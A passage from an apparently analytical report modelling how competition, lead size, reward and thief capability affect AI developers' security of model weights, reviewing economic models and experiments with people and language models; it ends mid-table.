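None of these payoffs includes the external loss, which is the harm to anyone other than the robbed developer. In the base case, thieves rob 2.25 of the three developers on average. If outsiders lose 100 points from each theft, they lose 225 points on average, more than twice the reward the developers are competing for. The developers would still choose z = 0.25 however large this loss was.

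Outsiders may be even less safe than this average suggests. If the first stolen copy does most of the harm, their risk depends on whether any of the three developers loses its weights. In the base case, the chance of at least one theft is 98 per cent if the thefts are independent. Even if two developers had complete security and the third's security stayed at 0.25, the chance would be 75 per cent.

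Gordon and Loeb's original model also leaves out losses to others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension that adds them to the company's own loss. In the earlier example, the company had $400,000 at stake and spent $41,421. If outsiders have another $1.2 million at stake, the best spending for everyone together is about $183,000, which would halve the chance that an attack succeeds compared with spending $41,421. The company has no commercial reason to spend the extra money, with or without a race. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, the former US security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Losses to outsiders could produce this mismatch even if the companies believe what they say.

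One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm to others. In the theft model, such a charge has the same effect as D, so a charge of 10 points per theft would bring all three developers in the base case to complete security, even if the harm to outsiders were far greater. But the authorities can charge only for thefts that somebody discovers. If half go unnoticed, the charge has to be 20 points.

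The developers could also agree to adopt complete security. In the base case, each would gain 12.5 points if all three kept the agreement. But if the thief is a state that spies quietly and never competes with its victims, θ and D may both be close to zero. Each developer then expects 33.3 points with no security, the same as if all three had complete security. They would gain nothing from an agreement, and the entire loss would fall on people outside the race.

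## Do more competitors mean weaker security?

In the theft model's base case, two equal developers each choose a security level of 0.67, three choose 0.25 and five choose 0.04. With six or more, no developer protects its weights. The thieves are equally capable in all these races and security slows a developer by the same amount, so only the number of developers differs.

Slowing down hurts a developer more when it has more rivals, because it falls behind all of them at once. Suppose a precaution cuts a developer's odds against each rival by 10 per cent. With one equal rival, its odds of winning fall from 1:1 to 0.9:1, so its chance falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent, a loss of about 5 per cent of its original chance. With four equal rivals, its chance falls from 20 to 18.4 per cent, a loss of about 8 per cent. The precaution protects the same share of the reward in both races, so the developer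 with four rivals gives up a larger share of its chance of winning for the same protection.

The first few rivals make the most difference. In the formula, the proportional loss from a little more security is a(1 − p). The factor 1 − p rises from 1/2 with two developers to 2/3 with three and 4/5 with five, but it never exceeds 1. Developers may therefore keep a measure that slows them only slightly, no matter how many rivals they face. In the base case, complete security cuts a developer's odds against each rival by 70 per cent. If it cut them by less than 39 per cent, every developer would choose complete security, however many there were.

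### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

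Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, even for the firm that gets there. The firms go on racing anyway, because a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm may therefore as well stay in and try to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025) likewise concludes that such a race stops only if firms themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe.

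Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources make AGI safer because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous, presumably because the pressure to keep up leads firms to spend most of the extra resources on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

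The kind of competitor matters as well as the number. In the same model, a government project that puts safety before speed can lower the risk even though it adds a competitor, because private firms respond by being more careful.

A theft resembles the catastrophe in this model only to the extent that it hurts developers other than the victim. If a theft hurts only the victim, a developer can protect itself whatever its rivals do, and has no reason to stay in a race that it expects to leave it worse off.

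### What a month of delay has to be worth

Gan calculated how beneficial a month of delay must be for a racing developer to accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a constant share of its computing power into making its AI more capable and 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about how to control its AI at each new level of capability.

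In Gan's model, if three developers each put half of their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75 per cent as the upper end of a range.

The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard, added up over the whole period. A value of 1 per cent means that the total hazard falls by 0.01. For comparison, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. A racing developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

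Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

which Gan calls the racing hurdle.

The first term accounts for waiting. A developer that finishes a month later gets its payoff a month later, and discounting at the rate r reduces that payoff by 0.25 per cent. With N developers, each one's work creates only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when one slows down alone, the hazard falls by only one Nth of the value of a month. The value of a month must therefore be N times r to make up for the wait.

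The second term is about losing the prize. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. It is 0.075 per month, so a developer that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the odds of winning that it would have if it were level with that rival. N − 1 is the number of rivals that gain when a developer delays. π here is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake, which also includes the business each one keeps if it loses the race but there is no catastrophe.

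With three developers, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule set the same speed for everyone, the hurdle would be only 0.25 per cent, because nobody would lose the prize by waiting and the delay would lower the whole hazard. The table shows the results for two, three and four developers.

| Developers | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
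|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The fourth developer pushes all of them to the maximum, since 5 per cent always goes to safety. A fifth changes nothing further.

The 8.3 per cent does not measure how real companies behave, because Gan chose κ so that three developers would put exactly half of their computing power into research. The rise with each added developer is better supported, because Gan proved that the hurdle goes up with N for any positive values of the other quantities. But the proof assumes that a new developer adds no danger of its own. At a given speed, three developers together create the same hazard as two, and each is responsible for a smaller part of it.

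This assumption fits theft poorly, because every new developer has another set of weights to steal. Gan also calculated the case in which each developer creates a fixed hazard. With the same prize and κ, the formula gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 per cent for two, three, four and five developers. Beyond three, each developer has slightly less reason to race, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what all of them have at stake. Total risk still rises from one developer to five in Gan's calculations, because the hazard each new developer adds outweighs any extra care the developers take.

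### When an extra rival makes developers more careful

Polborn, one of the three economists who developed the model with a fixed pool of resources, had earlier found the opposite effect. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he concluded that competitors are most reckless when there are two of them, and that adding more makes each one more careful.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how few restrictions to put on a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the strongest player is the most likely to win a prize. But if even one player goes beyond an unknown threshold, there is a catastrophe and every player loses 1, which is more than the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 0.1 and strength matters moderately (a decisiveness of 3 in Polborn's formula), the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7 per cent with two players to 6.1 per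 cent with three and 4.5 per cent with five. At a decisiveness of 30, it falls from 42 per cent to 39 and 32 per cent.

With more players, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The main loss does not shrink, because a catastrophe that kills a player is just as bad for that player however many rivals it has.

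The gain from speed shrinks in the same proportion in the theft model, but in the base case the expected loss from theft shrinks faster. This is because a developer loses something to theft only if it wins, and with five developers each wins a fifth of the time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a careless team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins.

A loss that the victim suffers whether or not it wins works more like Polborn's catastrophe. The next table adds such a loss, D, to the base case and keeps the reward at 100 points.

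| Developers | Security chosen if D = 0 | Security chosen if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.85 |

When D is 5, security falls at first and then recovers as the number of developers grows. With ten developers, each can expect at most 10 points from the race, so a loss of 5 points is large by comparison. Whether competition weakens security therefore depends on what the victim of a theft loses. More rivals make a developer less careful if it would lose mainly its future winnings, but if it faces fines, lawsuits or the loss of an existing business, a crowded race can make it more careful than it would be in a race among four.

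Competition can also slow companies down for a less admirable reason. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes delay releasing AI so that a rival discovers the dangers first. At other times they release it too early to gain a first-mover advantage, which is more likely when their technologies are more alike.

### One careless developer is enough

An extra rival may leave outsiders less safe even if it makes every developer more careful, because a thief who wants an advanced AI model needs to steal from only one developer. If each developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 20 per cent with one developer, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. Five is a realistic number, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the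 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, along with the chip maker Nvidia.

To keep the chance of at least one theft at 20 per cent, each of three developers would have to lower its own risk to about 7 per cent, and each of five to about 4 per cent. In the table, ten developers with a D of 5 are much better protected than three, at 0.85 compared with 0.63, but the chance of at least one theft is still higher with ten, at 80 per cent compared with 76 per cent.

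Thefts may not be independent. If all developers use the same software and a spy agency finds a flaw in it, they could all lose their weights together. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than 67 per cent, but each success would yield more models. A spy agency also has a limited number of skilled people, so five targets don't necessarily attract five times as many attacks. But an agency that can choose its target will look for the worst-protected one, so the lowest level of protection matters more than the average.

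Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Hal Varian compared systems that depend on everyone's combined effort with systems that depend on the least effort anyone makes, such as a flood wall that protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. In a weakest-link system, the party with the least to gain from protection, relative to its cost, sets the level of security for everyone. Adding parties makes such a system less reliable because a newcomer may have even less reason to invest in protection.

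Polborn cites a 1983 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that people contribute considerably more to a common good that depends on its weakest link than to an ordinary one. Nobody can leave the work to others when a single gap ruins it for all. Competition undoes much of this effect. In Polborn's model, a player that is more careful than its least careful rival gives up strength without preventing anything, so it relaxes its restrictions too. All players end up with the same level of restrictions, and the player that values victory most determines how low that level can be.

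### Guarding a model that a rival will lose anyway

The same reasoning applies to a developer whose product closely resembles a rival's. Suppose a foreign company wants to compete with developers A and B, whose models are almost equally good. If the company steals B's weights, A loses customers just as it would if the company had stolen A's weights. So A's security helps A only when B's security also holds.

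Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this kind of dependence in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In their main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. An airline gains less from its own screening when the other airlines screen less. Some airlines would pay for screening only if the rest did, so there can be one equilibrium in which every airline screens and another in which none does.

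A small change to the theft model produces both problems. Suppose the winner loses a share of its reward if thieves obtain any developer's weights, not just its own. With two developers, A and B, and a share of one half, as in the base case, both now choose zero security, down from 0.67. Even if B were completely secure, A would do better to cut its security a little and gain speed. That cut makes B's security less useful to B, so B cuts its own, and the cuts continue until neither has any security.

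If a theft costs the winner 80 per cent of its reward instead of 50, the race model has two equilibria, in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both choose complete security and each expects 50 points. In the other, both choose no security and each expects only 10 points. Neither then wants to add security, because protecting one AI model is useless while thieves can take the other. Before the change to the race model, complete security was the only equilibrium at 80 per cent.

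This free-riding is strongest when the leading models are close in quality and the thief will be satisfied with any of them. It is weaker when a robbed company suffers harm that its rivals don't, such as fines or lost trust. A company facing such harm may even gain by being slightly harder to rob than its rivals, since a thief who needs only one copy will steal from one of them instead. This doesn't benefit outsiders, because the thief still gets a model.

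### What happened in software markets

Software companies have long faced a similar choice between speed and security. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecure software often results from sensible business decisions. Many software markets reward the first product to attract many users, because other companies then write programs for it and customers find it costly to switch. A company can therefore profit by releasing a product quickly and fixing its security in a later version. Strict security at the start can also annoy the outside programmers whose support the company needs.

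Anderson's argument fits the theft model. It explains why companies might neglect security but doesn't measure how the number of competitors affects them.

A later study measured this and found that competition helped. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, examined how long software companies took to release a repair, or patch, for flaws that several of them shared. Companies released patches sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They were also quicker when companies in other markets had it, although those companies were not competing for the same customers.

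The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of a product's life. Anderson wrote about the period before release, when security work delays the launch. Arora and colleagues studied products already on sale. A company doesn't lose its place as first to market by patching a released product, and customers can see whether a rival fixed the same flaw sooner.

Protecting model weights is closer to the situation before a launch. The measures that slow work the most affect the researchers building the next model, and customers can't easily see how well a company guards its weights. Competition should do more to improve the security that customers care about directly, such as keeping their own documents private.

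*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI accidents. It predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many ordinary kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. But it argues that AI companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes, and cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

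### Language models in a race game

Researchers can vary the number of competitors in an experiment, which is hard to do in a real industry. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play companies in a race. Each round, every player chose either safe development, which moved it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds and ended at a moment the players couldn't predict. Whoever was ahead won 100 points, but then risked losing everything it had earned. This risk was greater the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the game.

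Two small OpenAI models played in groups of three, four and five, with each group made up of copies of the same model. The table shows how often they chose unsafe development.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. Pham and colleagues don't treat the differences as an effect of group size, because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions. If everyone played safe, each player gained a third of a point per round in a group of three but lost a fifth of a point in a group of five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

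It is also unclear how well language models of this size follow such a game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of the two-player version. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The wording of the instructions affected unsafe choices much more than the number of players did. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano.

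## Does a larger lead buy more security?

A developer two years ahead of its closest rival can spend six months on security and still finish first, so it is intuitive to want a careful developer to have a large lead. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this intuition, because a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes precautions in proportion to its lead. But a larger lead also puts the closest rival further behind, and thieves can steal from that rival too.

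### Favourites and outsiders

A lead improves a developer's chance of winning. The table shows how much security a developer chooses in the theft model at different chances of winning, after all developers have made their choices. The middle column is the base case, and the right-hand column adds a loss D of 5 points for each theft, whoever wins the race.

| Chance of winning | Security chosen if D = 0 | Security chosen if D = 5 |
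|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 23% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 |

In the base case, the favourite is the most careful. A developer with more than a 58 per cent chance of winning chooses complete security, and one with a chance of one in six or less chooses none. This is because slowing down reduces a favourite's chance of winning by a smaller proportion. Adding 0.01 of security reduces a 60 per cent chance by about 0.5 per cent of its value and a 10 per cent chance by about 1.1 per cent, while protecting an equal share of the reward in both cases.

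When D is 5, security is lowest at a 23 per cent chance of winning and rises again below that, because a developer with little chance of winning loses less of it by adding security. Adding 0.01 of security lowers a 50 per cent chance by 0.3 percentage points but a 10 per cent chance by only 0.11, while the saving on D is the same in both cases. The least careful developer is therefore one that is behind but still has a realistic chance of winning. A company in fifth place with a large existing business to lose may guard its weights better than the company in third.

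### The follower cuts back

A head start can raise the leader's security but lower its rival's. Suppose two developers race in the base case, and developer A's head start gives it 2 to 1 odds of winning if both choose the same security. A then chooses security of 0.88 and B chooses 0.50. If neither had a head start, both would choose 0.67.

A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 56 per cent because A has slowed down more than B. A gives up about two-thirds of its advantage over an even chance in return for better protection. This is how a leader would behave if the intuitive case were right.

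Outsiders gain much less from A's lead. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves rob at least one of the two developers is 56 per cent with or without the head start. When the two models are almost equally useful to thieves, the lead mostly changes which developer they rob. It helps outsiders only if B's model is far enough behind to do less harm once stolen.

### Luck and knowledge of the rival

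How much a lead is worth depends on how far luck decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this with a logistic contest between two states. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its precaution, and the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

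In the theft model, which uses the same kind of contest, a is decisiveness multiplied by the performance lost to complete security. The base case has a decisiveness of 6 and a loss of 0.2, so a is 1.2. If decisiveness doubles to 12, so that smaller advantages decide the race, two equally capable developers choose no security at all, instead of a security level of 0.67. A leader can still reach complete security, but the capability lead it needs rises from 0.17 to 0.31.

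Decisiveness also determines whether rivals are safer knowing each other's positions. This knowledge makes them more careful if they are far apart and less careful if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that. As decisiveness falls, a small advantage has less effect on who wins, so nearly tied states have less reason to cut corners and quickly become more careful. Weak states, which cause much of the danger when knowledge is private, change their choices more slowly.

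In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race began when the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a narrow Soviet lead. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but he then hurried the American satellite programme, which succeeded four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race.

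These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The missile and satellite cases also provide more evidence of how fast the two sides moved than of which precautions they dropped.

### When a wider gap is more dangerous

A follower may take more risks because it is behind, in which case catching up makes it more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows when this happens in a model where two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any time, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing, where e is the level of enmity, and −1 if there is a disaster.

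In a simplified case, the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 69 per cent chance of losing. Waiting is worth −e, and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.69e. At an enmity of 0.3, these values are −0.30 and −0.32, so the follower waits. At 0.8, they are −0.80 and −0.66, so it deploys. The follower switches from waiting to deploying at an enmity of about 0.35.

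If the follower had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, enmity would have to be above 0.92 before it took the same risk. A follower that is far enough behind therefore tends to give up. The most dangerous follower is capable enough to win with inferior technology and hostile enough to gamble on it. If it catches up, it understands the technology better and can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk, so a tie is safer than a gap. At moderate enmity, a gap is safer than a tie, because the follower deploys nothing until it has caught up.

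The leader may also hurry, to win before the follower causes a disaster that would hurt both. Stafford and colleagues found that this motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but that their result about gaps still holds. That version is closer to theft, where the victim usually bears more of the loss than its rival. But Stafford and colleagues looked only at the least risky equilibrium in each case, so real states could take more risk.

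The theft model leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. A follower cuts its security because it expects to lose less from a theft, even if it isn't hostile to the leader. Both models suggest that the most concerning follower is one that still has a fair chance of winning.

### Paying the follower to stop

A leader might instead persuade the follower to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops pursuing transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. The idea comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

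In the model, each side can pay for research in every period. Research may produce a useful discovery or an accident that harms both sides. One discovery will be transformative AI, but nobody knows which. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the other side an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

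When the ordinary benefits of AI are small, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal to end the race. When they are larger, the follower keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept a deal if the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it has little to fear. A leader with a very large lead may therefore be less willing to end the race than one with a modest lead.

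Higher stakes can help make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, no deal was possible at any gap, because the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything.

A leader that wants a follower not to race can do better by sharing discoveries with it than by paying it. If the leader pays the follower to do nothing, the gap grows until the follower can no longer threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. A follower that foresees this won't accept the first payment. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to restart the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal.

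A deal like this would remove the pressure that the race puts on the leader's security, but it also depends on that security, because the leader has little to offer if the follower can steal the older discoveries.

### People who fell behind in an experiment

In the models, developers calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The participants played in pairs, each as a company, under the rules that Pham and colleagues later gave to language models.

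Unsafe development moved a player further and also paid more in each round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and tied players split it.

Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the pair.

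Excluding the first round, participants chose unsafe development in 64 per cent of rounds when the maximum was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 than at 60 but did not find it. The result at 90 is striking because two players who were always unsafe could expect only about 7 units each over a game of average length, while two who were always safe could expect 59.

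Position had a less consistent effect than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26 per cent. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it 43 per cent of the time with one more step of lead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. If a player had just chosen unsafe development, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, position had no clear effect.

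The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han found no detectable link between participants' attitudes to risk and how they played. To measure those attitudes, each participant had picked one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

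Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned their analyses of position and the rival's moves in advance, and they warn against reading the findings as cause and effect. Players who often choose unsafe development tend to get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead.

The rules also resemble the theft model with D = 0, because losers could not suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose had no reason to be careful. The experiment therefore can't show whether a company that is behind would neglect security when a theft would lead to lawsuits or drive away existing customers. Unsafe development also earned more units in every round, so some players may have chosen it for that reason and not because of the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment has no comparison with people developing alone.

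The experiment shows that ordinary people will take large risks in a race even if they are not especially fond of gambling. But a company has investors, lawyers and far more than £2 at stake, and it decides on security over months. The 26 per cent figure is therefore no guide to how much security a company would add if its lead grew.

### Leads of a few weeks

Leads among the top AI developers are now short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. A company that used a month of such a lead to work on security would have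 less than three weeks left.

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at a score of 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. For another test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, gives scores of 65 for Anthropic's best model, 62 each for OpenAI's and Google's, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap between American and Chinese models is wider but harder to measure. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. Estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* estimates that models with freely available weights trail by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer that publishes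 its weights has no need to protect them from theft, so its place in the race is little evidence of its security.

Gan's model can roughly convert these months into odds. At its assumed rate, a year's lead multiplies the odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. The table applies that rate to two developers in the theft model's base case.

| Lead | Leader's security | Follower's security |
|---|---|---|
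| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Seven weeks | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Seven months | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| One year | 0.95 | 0.45 |

A lead of seven weeks has almost no effect. If leads mattered more for winning than Gan assumed, it would have a larger one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found public knowledge dangerous when developers are nearly tied and decisiveness is high. They expect decisiveness to be high when progress is rapid and predictable. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose in a straight line after September 2024, by 14 points a year, so progress on that measure has been fairly predictable. The frequent changes of leader are evidence against high decisiveness, because they suggest that a small advantage today doesn't settle who will be ahead in two months. Public scores leave out models that companies haven't released, so each developer knows its own position better than its rivals'.

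The number of close competitors matters more than a seven-week lead. With three equally advanced developers, each chooses 0.25 in the base case, and a seven-week lead over both rivals raises the leader's choice only to 0.28. With two equally advanced developers, each chooses 0.67. A leader with two rivals would have to be about 18 months ahead of both to choose that much, and even GPT-4 led for only about a year.

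## How does the reward for winning change security, and security the reward?

In the theft model's base case, a larger reward doesn't make developers choose less security. Each of three equal developers chooses a security level of 0.25 whether the reward R is 100 points or 100,000, because R drops out of the formula when the fixed loss D is zero. If the reward is ten times as large, developers lose ten times as much from delay, but they also lose ten times as much from theft, since the thief takes a fixed share. The gain and loss from a little more security therefore balance at the same level.

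### When a bigger reward does weaken security

The size of the reward matters when part of the loss from theft doesn't grow with it. Suppose the victim also loses 5 points per theft to legal bills and a damaged reputation, whether or not it wins the race.

| Reward | Fixed loss as a share of the reward | Security chosen by each of three developers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.63 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 0.44 |
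| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.29 |

As the reward grows, security falls towards 0.25, the level the developers would choose without the fixed loss. The first two-developer example worked the same way, because a theft there caused a fixed loss of 50 points.

A fixed fine therefore has less effect as AI becomes more valuable, while a fine set as a share of revenue keeps its effect. The pledge to give away very large profits, which Bova and colleagues studied, would reduce the reward for winning. If it cut the reward from 1,000 to 100, security would rise from 0.29 to 0.63. But if a theft cost the victim only a share of its winnings, the pledge would not change security.

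### How much of the reward a thief takes

Security responds much more strongly to θ, the share of the reward that the winner loses to theft. With no fixed loss, three developers choose security of 0.58 if a thief takes 60 per cent of the reward and 0.03 if the thief takes 45 per cent. Below about 44 per cent, they choose no security. This threshold is about 38 per cent with two developers and 49 per cent with five.

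If a state spies on its victim but never competes with it, the share is close to zero, and the victim has almost no commercial reason to slow down for security.

When the thief does compete, the share depends on how well it can use what it steals. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, modelled two firms, A and B. Only A can make a scientific breakthrough, but either firm can turn it into a product, and the first to do so gets the whole reward, π. B can get the breakthrough only by spying. Once A has made it, A's expected payoff is

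(λ_A π − c_A)/(r + λ_A)

if A is developing the product alone. Here λ_A is how fast A works, c_A is what the work costs and r is the rate at which A discounts the future. If B has stolen the breakthrough and works at speed λ_B, the bottom line becomes r + λ_A + λ_B and the top line stays the same. The theft therefore costs A a share

θ = λ_B/(r + λ_A + λ_B)

of its payoff. The reward cancels out, which supports the theft model's assumption that a thief takes a fixed share. If λ_A, λ_B and r are all equal, the share is a third. It rises to a half if the thief works twice as fast as its victim, and to 60 per cent if it works three times as fast. In the theft model, those shares lead three developers to choose security of 0, 0.25 and 0.58.

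A thief that is short of computer chips gets less out of a stolen model, so the victim loses less and has less reason to guard against the theft. Export controls on chips could therefore weaken a developer's motive for security, even as they limit the damage from a theft.

The states most likely to steal may be the ones that can compete. American University (2024) describes research by Akoto, who found that states are more likely to spy on countries near their own technological level, where the stolen information is more useful. A state with AI companies a few months behind the leaders fits that description.

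Kao and Tadepalli (2026) estimated what such thefts have cost American companies in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*. They collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of economic espionage since the 1990s, four-fifths of them for the benefit of China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses.

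If 40 per cent were the right value of θ for AI, two equal developers would choose security of 0.17 and three would choose none. But revenue is not profit, and thefts that end in a prosecution may be unusually serious. Kao and Tadepalli also found that revenue fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for years. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models within months, so they may lose less. The 40 per cent is also far above the 6 per cent fall in share prices that the Council of Economic Advisers found in the week after news of stolen intellectual property, though investors may underestimate a loss that takes years to appear.

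The robbed companies barely changed how they shared knowledge. They kept hiring Chinese science graduates, filing patents with foreign inventors, and operating in the Chinese market. Kao and Tadepalli find this puzzling. One possible explanation, based on the theft model, is that restricting these activities would have slowed the companies down by more than the added protection was worth. But the study didn't measure spending on computer security, which the companies may have increased.

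### Small prizes and large risks

Developers can be reckless even when the prize is small compared with what they might lose. In Polborn's model, looser restrictions make a player stronger but can set off a catastrophe in which every player loses 1. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest two-player equilibrium for two values of the prize, assuming that risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen.

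| Value of winning | Decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 30 | Decisiveness 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
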